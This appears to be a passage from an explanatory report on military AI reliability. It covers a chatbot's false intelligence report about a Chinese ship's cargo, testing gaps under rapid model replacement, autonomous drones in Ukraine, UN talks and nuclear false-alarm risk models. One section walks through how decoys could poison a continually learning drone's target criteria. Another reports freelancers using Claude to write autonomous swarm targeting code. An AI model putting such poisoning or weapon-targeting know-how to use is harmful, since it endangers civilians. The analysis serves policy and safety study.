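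### Three million potential users

The analyst's organisation was encouraging almost everyone to use such tools. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered officials to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "alignment" means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

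He also told the department to eliminate "blockers", mentioning test and evaluation alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. That could mean making tests faster or running fewer of them. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

The department's metrics for AI may matter as much as its rules on permitted use. Hegseth asked for figures on the speed of deployment, the amount of use and the effect on missions, and said that the last two should largely determine future funding. The strategy's closest equivalent to a measure of accuracy is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he introduced in a passage about ideological bias. A count of use alone would record the cargo report as two successful uses of AI, one for the analysis and one for the formatting.

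One of the strategy's seven leading projects is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth advertised it for uses including deep research and formatting documents, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for two similar tasks, but nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil.

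More than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. These users made up over 40 per cent of the staff. If they entered 30 million prompts in total, the average was about 23 each, or roughly one a week. Many users would therefore have had little practice at noticing the tool's mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little experience of AI were the most inclined to follow its advice.

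Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN different parts of the government have different AI tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. This lets one command try something without waiting for the others. But commands share intelligence reports, and an officer who receives one may not know what checks the sender's rules required.

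Some longer-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, also told CNN that the technology has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This is an impression, not a measurement, and older officials may always have had similar concerns about younger colleagues.

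### Reliability records that expire

A Patriot battery has one main job, so testers know roughly what to test, but people can use a chatbot for any task they can type. Engineers might establish that it summarises reports well, but they would still know little about how well it recognises industrial goods from a manifest, and they may not learn that anyone uses it for manifests until something goes wrong. GenAI.mil could help, because a central platform can record what people ask. Testers could sample those requests every month and concentrate on the uses with the most serious consequences. They could not do this for an analyst who used a commercial chatbot outside the platform.

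Even for a known use, building a track record takes time. Suppose a command wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's cargo identifications contain a serious error. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 identifications in a row without a serious error. If its experts can check 250 a month against the original documents, that takes a year. But the supplier releases a new model after four months, and the command switches to it.

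| Time before replacement | Answers checked, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 2 months | 500 | 6 in 1,000 |

With a replacement every four months, the command never gets beyond the second row, however many years it continues. It could combine the results for three successive models and report 3,000 correct answers, but this would describe the average of the three, and the analysts are using only the current one. If the first two never made a serious error and the current one made 3 in 1,000 answers, the average would be 1 in 1,000.

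The old record still has some value, since new models are often related to their predecessors and usually more accurate. The command could also keep its 3,000 questions and their verified answers and test each new model on them in an afternoon, which would be far better than starting again. The test works only if the questions stay secret, because a model trained on the answers would score misleadingly well. Even then, the questions would be about last year's ships and smuggling methods, and the test would not show how analysts use the new model's answers.

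When the model improves, the reports can therefore improve by less. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and analysts, who have learned where it tends to go wrong, catch 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. The new model makes only 20 errors, but 8 are of an unfamiliar kind, and analysts catch just 20 per cent of those. About 2.4 of the familiar errors and 6.4 of the unfamiliar ones get through, or roughly 9 in total. The model makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but the number in finished reports falls by only about 12 per cent. The gap should narrow as analysts learn where the new model tends to go wrong, unless another replacement arrives first.

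A military may also change models for reasons unrelated to reliability. Anthropic's model Claude helped to flag targets in the Iran war, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI on the battlefield*. In March, the Pentagon called for Anthropic's technology to be out of military operations within six months, CBS News reports in *How the military is using AI in war*.

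The US military was also turning to other suppliers in the same period. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal for the chatbot Grok in February and agreements with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Hegseth's strategy requires systems whose components can be swapped at commercial speed, which makes it easier to get rid of a bad model but also easier to lose one that is well understood.

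### The case for moving fast

American officials argue that AI helps commanders make decisions sooner, and that the United States must not fall behind China. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, when the strategy came out. Delay can indeed be harmful. Without software, some intelligence may not be reviewed at all, as with Maven's drone video, and if the ship had been carrying nuclear components, leaving its manifest unread would have been a serious failure too.

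Waiting for a complete reliability record could also leave analysts with worse tools. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models are less likely than older chatbots to make things up. A command that tested each new model for a year before adopting it would always use a model at least a year old. Hegseth's strategy, like Anduril, treats failure as a way to learn faster, with feedback from users within days. That depends on users noticing and reporting the failures.

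These arguments are strong reasons to use chatbots for finding documents, drafting routine text and picking out manifests that deserve a closer look, but much weaker reasons to skip that closer look before an armed boarding. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in an hour, so unless this one was about to reach port, someone had time to trace the claim to the manifest before the aircraft took off. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Shen Yi of Fudan University warned of the risks when speed takes precedence over verification. China has an obvious interest in criticising the Pentagon, but American intelligence officials told CNN much the same.

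A human check did work in the end. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a commentary in a Japanese business magazine, credits the "human in the loop", the principle that a person must approve any use of force. It says the mistake was discovered only minutes before the operation, a detail missing from the other accounts. Chip.pl expresses less confidence in human checks, because people had put the question to the chatbot, distributed the report and begun to act on it before anybody found the mistake.

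It would help to know why officials took a closer look. If the Pentagon requires someone to review the original intelligence before every boarding, it has a safeguard that it can rely on and test. If the review happened only because one official found the claim odd, an error in the next report might be missed. TechRadar notes that there is no public information about what checks the report had already gone through.

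### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread, but didn't say how many. The cargo ship case isn't enough to estimate the number, because one known case is consistent with reviewers catching most serious errors or only a few. If reviewers catch a share *c* of all serious errors, they miss on average (1 − *c*)/*c* errors for each one they catch. That is about one missed error for every nine caught if the catch rate is 90 per cent, and nine missed errors for every one caught if it is 10 per cent.

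The cargo ship case was probably unusual, because a plan to board a Chinese vessel attracts senior officers' attention and gives them a strong reason to reread the evidence. Nobody has such a reason to check a false sentence that adds a name to a watch list or makes an analyst slightly more suspicious of a harmless company. The effects of such a sentence may also be hard to trace back to a chatbot. The share of errors caught could therefore be much lower in ordinary reports than in reports that lead officers to launch aircraft.

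The Pentagon could estimate the number of missed errors by having two teams check the same sample of old reports against the original documents. Suppose the first team finds 20 serious errors and the second finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's errors, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about a quarter of all the errors, which would put the total at around 60. The two lists contain 30 different errors, which leaves about 30 that neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

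The estimate would be too low if both teams found the same easy errors and missed the same hard ones, which is likely if they used the same chatbot. If all 15 errors the second team found were also on the first team's list, the method would give a total of 20 and suggest that none were left to find. At least one team would therefore need to work from the original documents without AI. That is slow, but it would not delay any operation because the reports are already old. The resulting error rate would apply only to the models analysts used for those reports, and the Pentagon will have replaced some of those models by the time the teams finish.

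## New systems: drones that choose targets in Ukraine

Nobody can call back a drone that has no radio, whereas officials could cancel the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship because they had time to reread the documents and could reach the boarding party. Two reports in 2026 described drones without radios attacking people in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In one, ten Ukrainian drones searched part of the front and killed Russian soldiers. In the other, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

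If the reports are right, these drones were autonomous weapons. Such weapons don't have to use AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Israel's Harpy has worked this way for years, but it homes in on enemy radars, which few civilian objects resemble. The newer drones are cheap and use cameras to look for trucks, fuel tanks or people.

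### How jamming encouraged onboard targeting

An ordinary attack drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies so that the drone can't pick out the commands. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a drone receives 400 times as much power from a jammer 500 metres away as from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. Jammers usually stand close to what they protect, so pilots tend to lose control near the target, when steering matters most.

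Engineers automated that last stretch first. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, says this had until then been the only task for which either side used machine vision on a large scale. Some Ukrainian interceptors work similarly against Russia's Shahed attack drones. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, one system automates 95 per cent of the interception, but an operator still selects the Shahed and orders the attack.

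Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Russia's V2U drone seems to get around this by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This can bring a drone to the right district without any radio signal, but a pilot who has lost the video feed cannot mark a target there. Unless the target is a fixed position on the map, the drone's software has to choose it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cuts off their operators.

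| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Effect of losing the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot, from live video | The attack usually fails |
| Automatic guidance over the last stretch | The pilot, from live video | The drone continues to the marked target |
| Onboard target choice | Software, within an area or list of objects that people set | None, but nobody can cancel the attack |

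Jamming made onboard targeting attractive, but it is not the only solution. Both armies also fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a pilot in control until the end of the flight.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian story has a single source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone company Aero Center. He told it to New Scientist magazine at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, and it became public on 10 June 2026.

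According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the magazine's report, a unit had sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. After about ten minutes, the drones switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack everything their software recognised in a set area. Nobody could see their video or intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

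This evidence is rather thin. Nobody has published footage or other direct proof, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Artillery or a piloted drone could also have killed soldiers on this heavily contested part of the front. The inspection would be convincing only if someone had seen the soldiers alive just before the launch and knew that nothing else had hit the area since. The date is also a little uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy placed it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one near Bakhmut was in 2023.

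Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, and a story about deadly autonomous drones is good advertising for it. He wants Ukraine's Ministry of Defence to change its rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But it would be odd to invent, at an embassy event, a story in which Ukrainian forces do something that Ukraine's rules now forbid.

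Even if the account is true, it doesn't show that the drones worked well, or support Kokhanovskyy's claim about the search area that "we know everything will be dead." Ten drones are reported to have hit two soldiers and a truck, so unless several attacked the same target, at least seven hit nothing that anyone recorded.

Some later accounts sound more certain than the evidence allows. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that the swarm killed at least two combatants, and expresses doubt only about whether this was the first time. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that humans have died at the sole discretion of an AI. That may have been right in June. The best-known earlier candidate was a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and the 2021 UN report that mentioned it did not confirm any deaths.

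### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a drone flying in a group of about six exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that no human chose the final target. They believe operators sent the drone to this particular petrol station, where its software searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank.

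Part of their case is that the drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and that none of the six was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route.

The investigators also found Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American company Nvidia, inside drones that had struck the city. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product. The module costs a few hundred dollars, and students and start-ups use it for many kinds of projects. It could run target recognition, but it could equally well be used only to match camera images to a map.

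The module's contents are therefore the most important evidence. The module was not encrypted, so the Ukrainian experts could look at its terrain images and read its code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. If they are right, the drone did more than navigate. However, the public has only their description of the code, and they work for one side in the war.

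The reporters examined two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That description seems likely to be right, but it depends partly on the fatal drone having been the same type as the two the reporters examined.

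Even if the investigators' account is entirely correct, people chose the petrol station as the target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded before it reached the tanks. The immediate cause of the deaths was apparently bad steering, not a wrong identification. A piloted drone aimed at the same tanks might have killed the same people, or more if the propane had exploded. Near Bakhmut, by contrast, the software reportedly had a whole area to search, which left much more of the choice of target to it.

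Neither report supports an estimate of how often these drones fail. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, but the number of launches is unknown. The army that launches them may not know the failure rate either, because a drone without a radio sends no data back and usually destroys its own computer on impact. Investigators learn most from drones that didn't explode, which may not be typical.

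### Fixed software and software that keeps learning

In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej distinguishes static systems from continual learning systems. A static system learns only from a fixed set of data before it is used, while a continual learning system keeps updating itself with new data during use. Most AI systems are static, and Areej says that neither of the two attacks involved software adapting to battlefield data. A drone that has no radio and destroys itself in an attack could hardly pass on what it had learned.

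A fixed network reacts to a changing scene without learning from it. It produces different outputs for different images, and it should produce the same output whenever it receives the same image. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes of machine learning systems' "ability to adapt in real time", but that does not describe a fixed network if adapting means learning.

This is why certification suits fixed software better. If testers show a fixed network 3,000 pictures, they are testing the same network that will fly. Their main worry is distribution shift, meaning that the battlefield may not look like the pictures. With continual learning, the network changes as well. Each update replaces its internal numbers, *θ*, with *θ* + Δ, where Δ depends on the latest data. The testers measured the error rate at the original *θ*, so after a thousand updates their certificate no longer describes the network in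 use.

An enemy can supply some of the data that determine Δ. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what a system observes. Suppose a reusable drone recognises military trucks only by their length. It attacks anything whose length is within 1 metre of a stored average, which starts at 8 metres. After each attack, it moves the average a tenth of the way towards the length of the vehicle it hit.

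The enemy, who knows roughly how the drone learns, puts out decoys that are each 0.9 metres shorter than the current average. The drone accepts every one, and each lowers the average by 0.09 metres, which is too little to look suspicious. After 12 decoys the average is 6.92 metres, and the drone ignores real trucks. After 17 it is 6.47 metres, and the drone will attack civilian vans 5.5 metres long.

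Decoys can fool fixed software too, but the software would make the same mistake with later decoys as with the first, and engineers at home could reproduce and fix it. But a weapon capable of continual learning might have coped with Ukrainian snow sooner than Maven's models, which had to wait for retraining.

A sensible compromise is to collect data in the field, retrain the software at home, and test it before sending out a new version that stays fixed in use. This gives people a chance to notice the decoys before they affect the weapon. But every version needs a new round of tests, which an army in a hurry may be tempted to shorten.

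### How a new weapon gets approved

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I, requires its members to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and Britain are members. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

The lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. For a drone that chooses its own targets, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one where the army intends to use it. Such statistics hardly matter for a rifle, because the soldier aims it. The legal review of a drone can therefore be no better than the tests that measure these mistakes. Governments rarely publish the reviews, so outsiders usually can't judge how much test data the lawyers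 had.

American autonomous weapons also come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic tests against an opponent who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks.

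The 2023 version also requires a system to go through test and evaluation again if machine learning changes how it operates. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out a weapon that updates itself during a battle, because the weapon would have to be retested after every update.

Rules like these depend on people who can tell a demanding trial from an easy one. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge its trials. The armed services carry out the trials, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that much of its work was redundant. The services kept their own testers, so the cut may not reduce the number of trials, but it leaves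 fewer independent people to object to a poor one.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats testing as a possible "blocker" and lets a board waive requirements that are not law. Congress wrote DOT&E's main duties into law, but Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so its requirements are probably easier to waive or rewrite. DOT&E may also give cheap drones little attention, because its legal role centres on major programmes.

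In Ukraine, testing and fighting have partly merged. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that the maker of the Shahed interceptor had gone from a prototype to successful combat use in less than a year. Combat is a realistic test, and an interceptor that misses over open country does limited harm, but a trial over a city can do more. If Russia was testing its drones in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukraine says, the trial killed the kind of people whom testing should protect.

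### The fear of falling behind

Competition may shorten testing even if every government would prefer to test properly. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* that faster AI-enabled forces push adversaries to develop similar capabilities to avoid falling behind. As a simple example, suppose two rivals each decide whether to test a new weapon fully or rush it into service. The invented scores below are for one rival, and higher is better.

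| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

This result depends heavily on the value of 4 for getting ahead of a careful rival. If rushed weapons failed so often that getting ahead was worth only 2, a country that expected its rival to test would do better to test as well, though it would still rush if it expected its rival to rush. Neither side would then gain by starting a race, but either might start one because it feared the other's plans.

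In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that this may be true of Russia, but it gives no reason to think that a British weapon would work without a human choosing its targets.

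Britain could stop requiring humans to choose targets and still test each weapon for years. The arms-race argument holds only if the same fear also shortens testing. The American evidence for that is more direct, because Hegseth's strategy explicitly ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect systems. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, thinks governments in general are racing to use AI without fully understanding its accuracy or limits. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, and wants legal review and verified reliability before any deployment.

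Some developers of military AI probably have no office that tests their systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a small group of Russian freelancers had used Claude to write software for a drone swarm. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, the software could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and detonate without human approval. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* says it is unclear whether the group ever tried it in the field. Accuracy alone would not make such software lawful, because a drone could recognise people perfectly and still be unable to tell a soldier from a civilian.

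### Why armies hesitate

However, armies have good reasons to avoid weapons they can't trust. The Ukrainian test apparently has not been repeated. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) calls this understandable, because drones that attack anything in an area need careful planning and may hit civilians or their own side. It is also unclear whether the drones did better than pilots would have. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by Glavcom, considers human control more ethical and, at this stage of the war, more effective. Even activists who want a ban accept that nobody has deployed such drones widely yet, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

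American commanders showed similar caution in 2003 when, after the shootdowns, they took away the Patriot units' authority to fire. In 2026, a senior US special operations officer told troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

But an army compares a weapon with its alternatives. Suppose jamming stops 80 of every 100 piloted drones and the other 20 hit their targets. If 40 of every 100 autonomous drones found and hit a correct target, they would hit twice as many. A commander might well prefer them, even though the other 60 would miss or hit something else.

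Distrust of these drones is likely to protect an army's own soldiers better than it protects the other side's civilians. If 10 of those 60 drones hit the commander's own troops, the army would probably stop using them. If they hit civilians on the other side, only law, conscience or outside pressure would make it stop. There were no Russian troops in Zaporizhzhia, so the Russian army did not risk hitting its own soldiers there.

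Ukraine's restraint may not last either. Kokhanovskyy said that the authorities were discussing looser rules with defence companies. By July, according to Meduza, Fedorov had said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, though nobody had reported any deaths from them. This could mean that Ukrainian officials trust the software more, or that they feel they can't wait any longer. Published results from the Crimean tests would help to show which explanation is right.

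### The UN agrees to develop rules

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The 1980 convention already covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

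The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and that Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

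Most countries wanted more. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution that mentioned the risk of an arms race, and three voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the Geneva decision a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

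The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under such rules, the drones near Bakhmut would be illegal if Kokhanovskyy described them correctly, because they attacked soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia drone's software reportedly looked for propane tanks, so the drone might be subject only to restrictions, although it killed three people. The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover it, but governments would first have to agree on how much testing makes a weapon predictable enough.

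Checking compliance would also be difficult. The quadcopters near Bakhmut switched to autonomous mode in flight, so an inspector who saw one on the ground could not tell how its owners meant to use it. A rule on where armies may send such drones might be easier to enforce than a rule on what the software can do, since investigators can establish where one exploded.

The existing laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use, so KPBS goes too far in saying that these weapons will remain unregulated for at least the next two years. But those laws contain no specific limits on autonomy. If the United States or Russia blocks binding limits in 2028, the other countries could write a treaty without them. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997, though neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine treaty.

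## Estimating long-term risk: the case of accidental nuclear war

Drones that choose their own targets are so new that we have very little evidence for estimating their long-term risk. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and researchers have spent decades estimating how likely they are to be launched by mistake. These researchers can draw on official counts of false alarms, mathematical models and large surveys of experts. If the long-term risk of any military catastrophe could be estimated precisely, accidental nuclear war would be a good candidate.

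"Accidental nuclear war" can mean two kinds of mistake. In a strictly accidental launch, safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without an order from a country's leaders. In an inadvertent launch, leaders order a counterattack because they wrongly believe they are under attack. False alarms in warning systems mainly create a risk of inadvertent launch.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko, which did not use machine learning, indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly causing nuclear war.

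The article adds that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and the country's leaders would have had to order a launch. An estimate of the long-term risk requires the chance of war that night, but nobody can repeat the night with a different officer to find out whether it was one in two or one in 10,000.

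### From false alarms to an annual probability

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and adds up the rates of separate routes to the disaster.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for the United States and Russia. It follows the three-level American warning procedure. If one sensor indicates a missile, operators investigate. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the first, as when radar supports a satellite warning, they hold a threat assessment. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Barrett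 and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedure is roughly equivalent.

| Input | Value in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms (threat assessments) | None in four years, two in each of the other three | American records, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
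| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch after a false alarm reaches them | A wide spread of values | No known launch |

The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. If *x* is the rate of alarms that end in a launch, the chance of at least one launch in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

A simplified calculation starts with the serious alarms in the American records, which averaged 6/7 a year, or about 1.7 a year for two similar countries. If 1 in 60 of these alarms reaches the leaders, and leaders launch in one out of three such cases, the launch rate is 1.7 × 1/60 × 1/3, or about 0.0095 a year. This is a probability of just under 1 per cent a year.

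The high estimate of one in three comes from a standard formula for events that have never happened. The formula first treats every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which leaders did not launch. After *n* such cases, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had reached a leader as a possible attack. In 1995, Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. With *n* = 1, the formula gives one in three. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the annual risk in the simplified example would fall from about 1 per cent to 0.003 per cent. A single case is too little evidence to tell which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

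In the full model, a computer drew values for all the inputs 10,000 times. The mean annual probability of inadvertent war was 2 per cent and the median 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a factor of 350. In a second version, where leaders never believed an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and 90 per cent of the results were between 0.001 and 5 per cent, a factor of 5,000.

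Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the main version, although the average inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis a year. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a crisis. If the whole period since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts as one, it has lasted more than four years instead of the assumed 13 to 30 days.

Barrett and colleagues compared their result with the 37 years that the systems they modelled had been in place without a nuclear war. That record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above about 8 per cent. By the rule of three, the limit had fallen to about 6 per cent by 2026, which excludes only the top of the model's range.

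If warning systems produce fewer false alarms, the model's estimate of the risk falls by less than one would expect. Fewer past alarms mean fewer cases in which nobody escalated, so the formula assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the leaders. The model therefore probably understates the value of better sensors. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values. They think some inputs are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways of failing.

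### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for their judgement. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed nuclear experts, members of the American public and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The last column below converts the median estimates to a constant annual risk over 21 years.

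| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Annual equivalent of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

These figures include deliberate war. Williams and colleagues also asked about an inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030, using the definition from the fault-tree paper. The median was 1.3 per cent for experts and 0.1 per cent for superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The two medians are equivalent to roughly 0.23 and 0.02 per cent a year. The fault tree's median of 0.9 per cent a year is about four times the experts' figure and 50 times the superforecasters', although it covers only two countries.

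Williams and colleagues list earlier surveys whose medians range from about 0.05 to 2.2 per cent a year. Much of that spread comes from the surveys asking about different events. The highest figure, from 2005, is for any nuclear attack, while the lowest is for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports professional forecasters' estimate of 0.35 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. "The risk of nuclear war" could refer to almost any of these numbers unless the question is also given.

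When the research was discussed at a Harvard Kennedy School seminar in October 2025, the 2024 medians were still the ones available. Participants had answered between March and August 2024, well before the 2026 war with Iran.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI. Williams and colleagues came closest when they asked participants to imagine that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain had agreed on a way to assess AI models in nuclear command, control and communications, and suspended the use of high-risk ones. The median expert thought this would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. No one in either group thought it would increase the risk.

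This suggests that many participants were worried about AI in nuclear command, but the 20 per cent does not measure AI's share of the risk. The policy does not cover AI in conventional forces, and it would remove only the models that the five countries had judged dangerous. The answers therefore provide little evidence about whether safer models might help.

### How small disagreements grow

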